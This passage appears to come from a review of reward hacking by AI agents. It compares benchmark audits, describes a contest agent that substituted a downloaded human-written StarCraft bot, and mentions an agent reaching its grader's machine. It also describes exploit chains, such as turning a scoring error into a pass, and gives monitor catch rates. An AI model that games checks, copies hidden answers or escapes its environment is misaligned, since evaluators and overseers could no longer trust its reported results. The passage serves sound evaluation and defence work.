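Later studies cover a wide range of conditions. Desai and colleagues audited 1,300 runs of their long programming tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares models that use tools. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a new model, includes an audit of 4,352 runs.

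| Study | What the agents faced | How often they used an unintended solution |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Software repairs with one impossible test | 76% for GPT-5 |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% of judges' decisions; 20.8% to 76.1% by model |
| Desai and colleagues | Programming tasks lasting hours | 10.2% of runs; 0.5% to 26.0% among the models with the most runs |
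| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tasks that require tools | 0% to 13.9% by model |
| *Occamy-1.0* | The developers' own tasks | 4 of 4,352 runs |

No single rate of reward hacking describes agents in general. The two highest figures come from researchers who tempted the agent to cheat. The lowest comes from developers who had repeatedly audited their runs and closed the gaps they found. For example, they now add the grading files only after the agent has finished. All four remaining cases came from one task. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking in 69% of 456 runs, but they had selected those runs from more than 31,000, and some included exploits that researchers had deliberately elicited.

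In the SWE-Marathon audit, agents submitted 132 solutions designed to get around the scoring. The designers had built several layers of checks, and none of these solutions received a reward. The audit could count only attempts that left a trace. A run in which an agent cheated without leaving one would look like an honest success, so Desai and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds.

In October 2026, an AI agent publicly took an unintended route in a contest. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) describes the fan-run event, in which language models have an hour to write a bot, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft: Brood War*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept losing to bots written by people, then downloaded Stardust, one of the best human-made bots, and used it instead. The organizer restored the model's earlier code and let it continue.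 The model didn't need to exploit a programming error, because the contest rewarded wins and a strong bot was available to download.

Agents also got outside their intended test environments in 2026. In an early version of a task from *Incident-Arena* (2026), for example, an agent reached the machine that graded its work.

### How agents differ from speedrunners

Speedrunners look for unintended routes, but an agent may simply do the task as intended. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that in preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. Zhong and colleagues found a similar effect on short problems with contradictory tests, where GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the problems under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest.

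The effect isn't reliable, however. The same strict instructions left o3 at 33%. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning about invalid solutions lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, and one model's rate rose by 8.

Models also respond differently when researchers ask them to cheat. In the second round of the *Terminal Wrench* experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 42% of its runs, even when told to look for a way around it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in less than 2%. Benchmark designers can't rely on agents to behave well, because developers will run different models on the benchmark.

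An agent can also learn a route without looking for it. *Occamy-1.0* describes how this can happen in training. If developers select the highest-scoring runs as examples, they may include one in which the agent stumbled on an exploit, and further training then teaches the agent to repeat it. A similar selection process led the *Q\*bert* agent to hop around for points.

Another difference is that many hidden routes in games are slower or harder than normal play, and code execution in the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* is both. An agent that could easily do its task would gain nothing from a route like that.

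But the difficulty of the honest route matters. Desai and colleagues estimate that their tasks would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and every system they tested solved fewer than 30% on the first attempt. Copying a hidden answer takes much less work. This difference in effort is likely to grow as developers write harder tasks to keep up with stronger agents.

The timing of exploits fits this explanation. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, agents typically first tried an exploit 60% of the way through, after doing some legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents submit repeatedly, with feedback on each failure, raised the average cheating rate on contradictory tests from 33% to 38%. GPT-6 Astra took the other bot after a series of losses.

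Agents can already combine flaws. In 110 of the 419 exploits, one flaw gave the agent its opening and a different one produced the score. For example, an agent might gain control of a trusted file and then use it to trigger an error that the scoring program counts as a pass. Linking two flaws is far simpler than the route through the Minus World, the squid and Luigi, so the measured rates are evidence about short routes and don't show that today's agents would find a long one.

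The most important difference is that evaluators can inspect what an agent did. They don't need to list every route beforehand if they can recognize one afterward. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, agents had to work out which telecom records belonged together. One agent built a program to do this from the data provided. Another found the hidden answers online and converted them to the required format. Both got full marks because their submissions were indistinguishable to the scoring program, but the record of their actions shows which agent copied the answers.

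Inspection still misses many cheats, though. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on larger software tasks. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge runs, with the threshold set so that it would wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones. It caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 44% when it saw only the agent's actions and their results.

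The action that reveals a hack is also easy to miss. *Aligning Autoresearch* presents 169 hacked runs, most with hacks that the researchers inserted. The median run has 264 commands, but the median number of hacking commands is one.

Better records make it much easier to tell whether an agent exploited a flaw. BenchShield, which Zheng and colleagues built, records what happens in the test infrastructure, including which files reach the scoring program. They tested it on 144 runs of tasks in which the presence of a flaw didn't show whether the agent had used it. BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of the runs, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. A language model given the agent's transcript but not these records was right 36% of the time.

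### What evaluators can do

An evaluator who reports that a search found no unintended routes should also say how extensive the search was. Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of finding a particular route, and n independent attempts all fail. The probability that all n fail is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when p is 3/n. So n failures give reasonable confidence only that p is below about 3/n.

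Bercovich and colleagues' first round averaged about 22 attempts per task. Even if all 22 attempts on a task find nothing, there could still be a route that one attempt in eight would find. There is a 32% chance that all 22 would miss a route that one attempt in 20 would find, and agents would then find it regularly once developers had run the task a few hundred times.

This calculation also assumes that later agents search the same way as earlier ones. A useful report would therefore state which models were used, what instructions and tools they had, how much time they were given, and whether they could use the internet.

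An evaluation should distinguish a search for unknown routes from a test with planted ones. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known shortcuts to 89 tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This is a good way to compare models, but the software detects only the planted shortcuts, so a model that uses none of them may still have used another.

Evaluators should judge how an agent reached its result as well as the result. From the scores alone, the 132 failed attempts to cheat in SWE-Marathon would have looked like ordinary failures.

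Designers can prevent much of the cheating beforehand. Zheng and colleagues calculated which exploit routes each of six common protections would have closed. For four of their seven kinds of flaw, running the scoring program in a separate environment would have protected 82% to 95% of the affected tasks. None of the six protections helped when the scoring program treated an error as a pass, or when its criteria didn't capture what the task was about. Designers can fix the error handling, but when the criteria are weak, somebody has to look at how the agent met them.

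Letting agents stop and ask for human help can also reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tests fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought successful cheating close to zero for the models they tried, but agents then did worse on the ordinary tasks.

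Designers could also pay outsiders to look for routes. The maintainers of Terminal Bench, a leading benchmark for command-line work, had to revise 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review. New testers bring new habits, as Brady and colleagues saw. Payment matters because few people would search a benchmark for pleasure, as fans do with *Wind Waker*. An unclaimed bounty would be weak evidence that no route exists unless the designers also knew how many people had tried to claim it.

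Finally, evaluators should repeat the search when a better method or model becomes available. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to alternately find and patch flaws. This reduced the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks, and to zero within three rounds on two of them, WebArena and OSWorld. The patches removed real flaws, but the zero result shows only that BenchJack found no remaining way to hack the tasks.

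When one tool finds no exploits in a task, another might. Zheng and colleagues gave BenchJack and BenchShield the same tasks and the same language model, and checked how many exploits already known from agents' runs each tool could reconstruct from the task files. On Terminal-Bench 3, BenchJack recovered 23% of the complete routes in five attempts, and BenchShield recovered 77%. The comparison comes from BenchShield's own developers, but it shows how much a failure to find exploits can depend on the tool. BenchShield's search cost about $2 per task, so an evaluator could afford to repeat it for every major new model.
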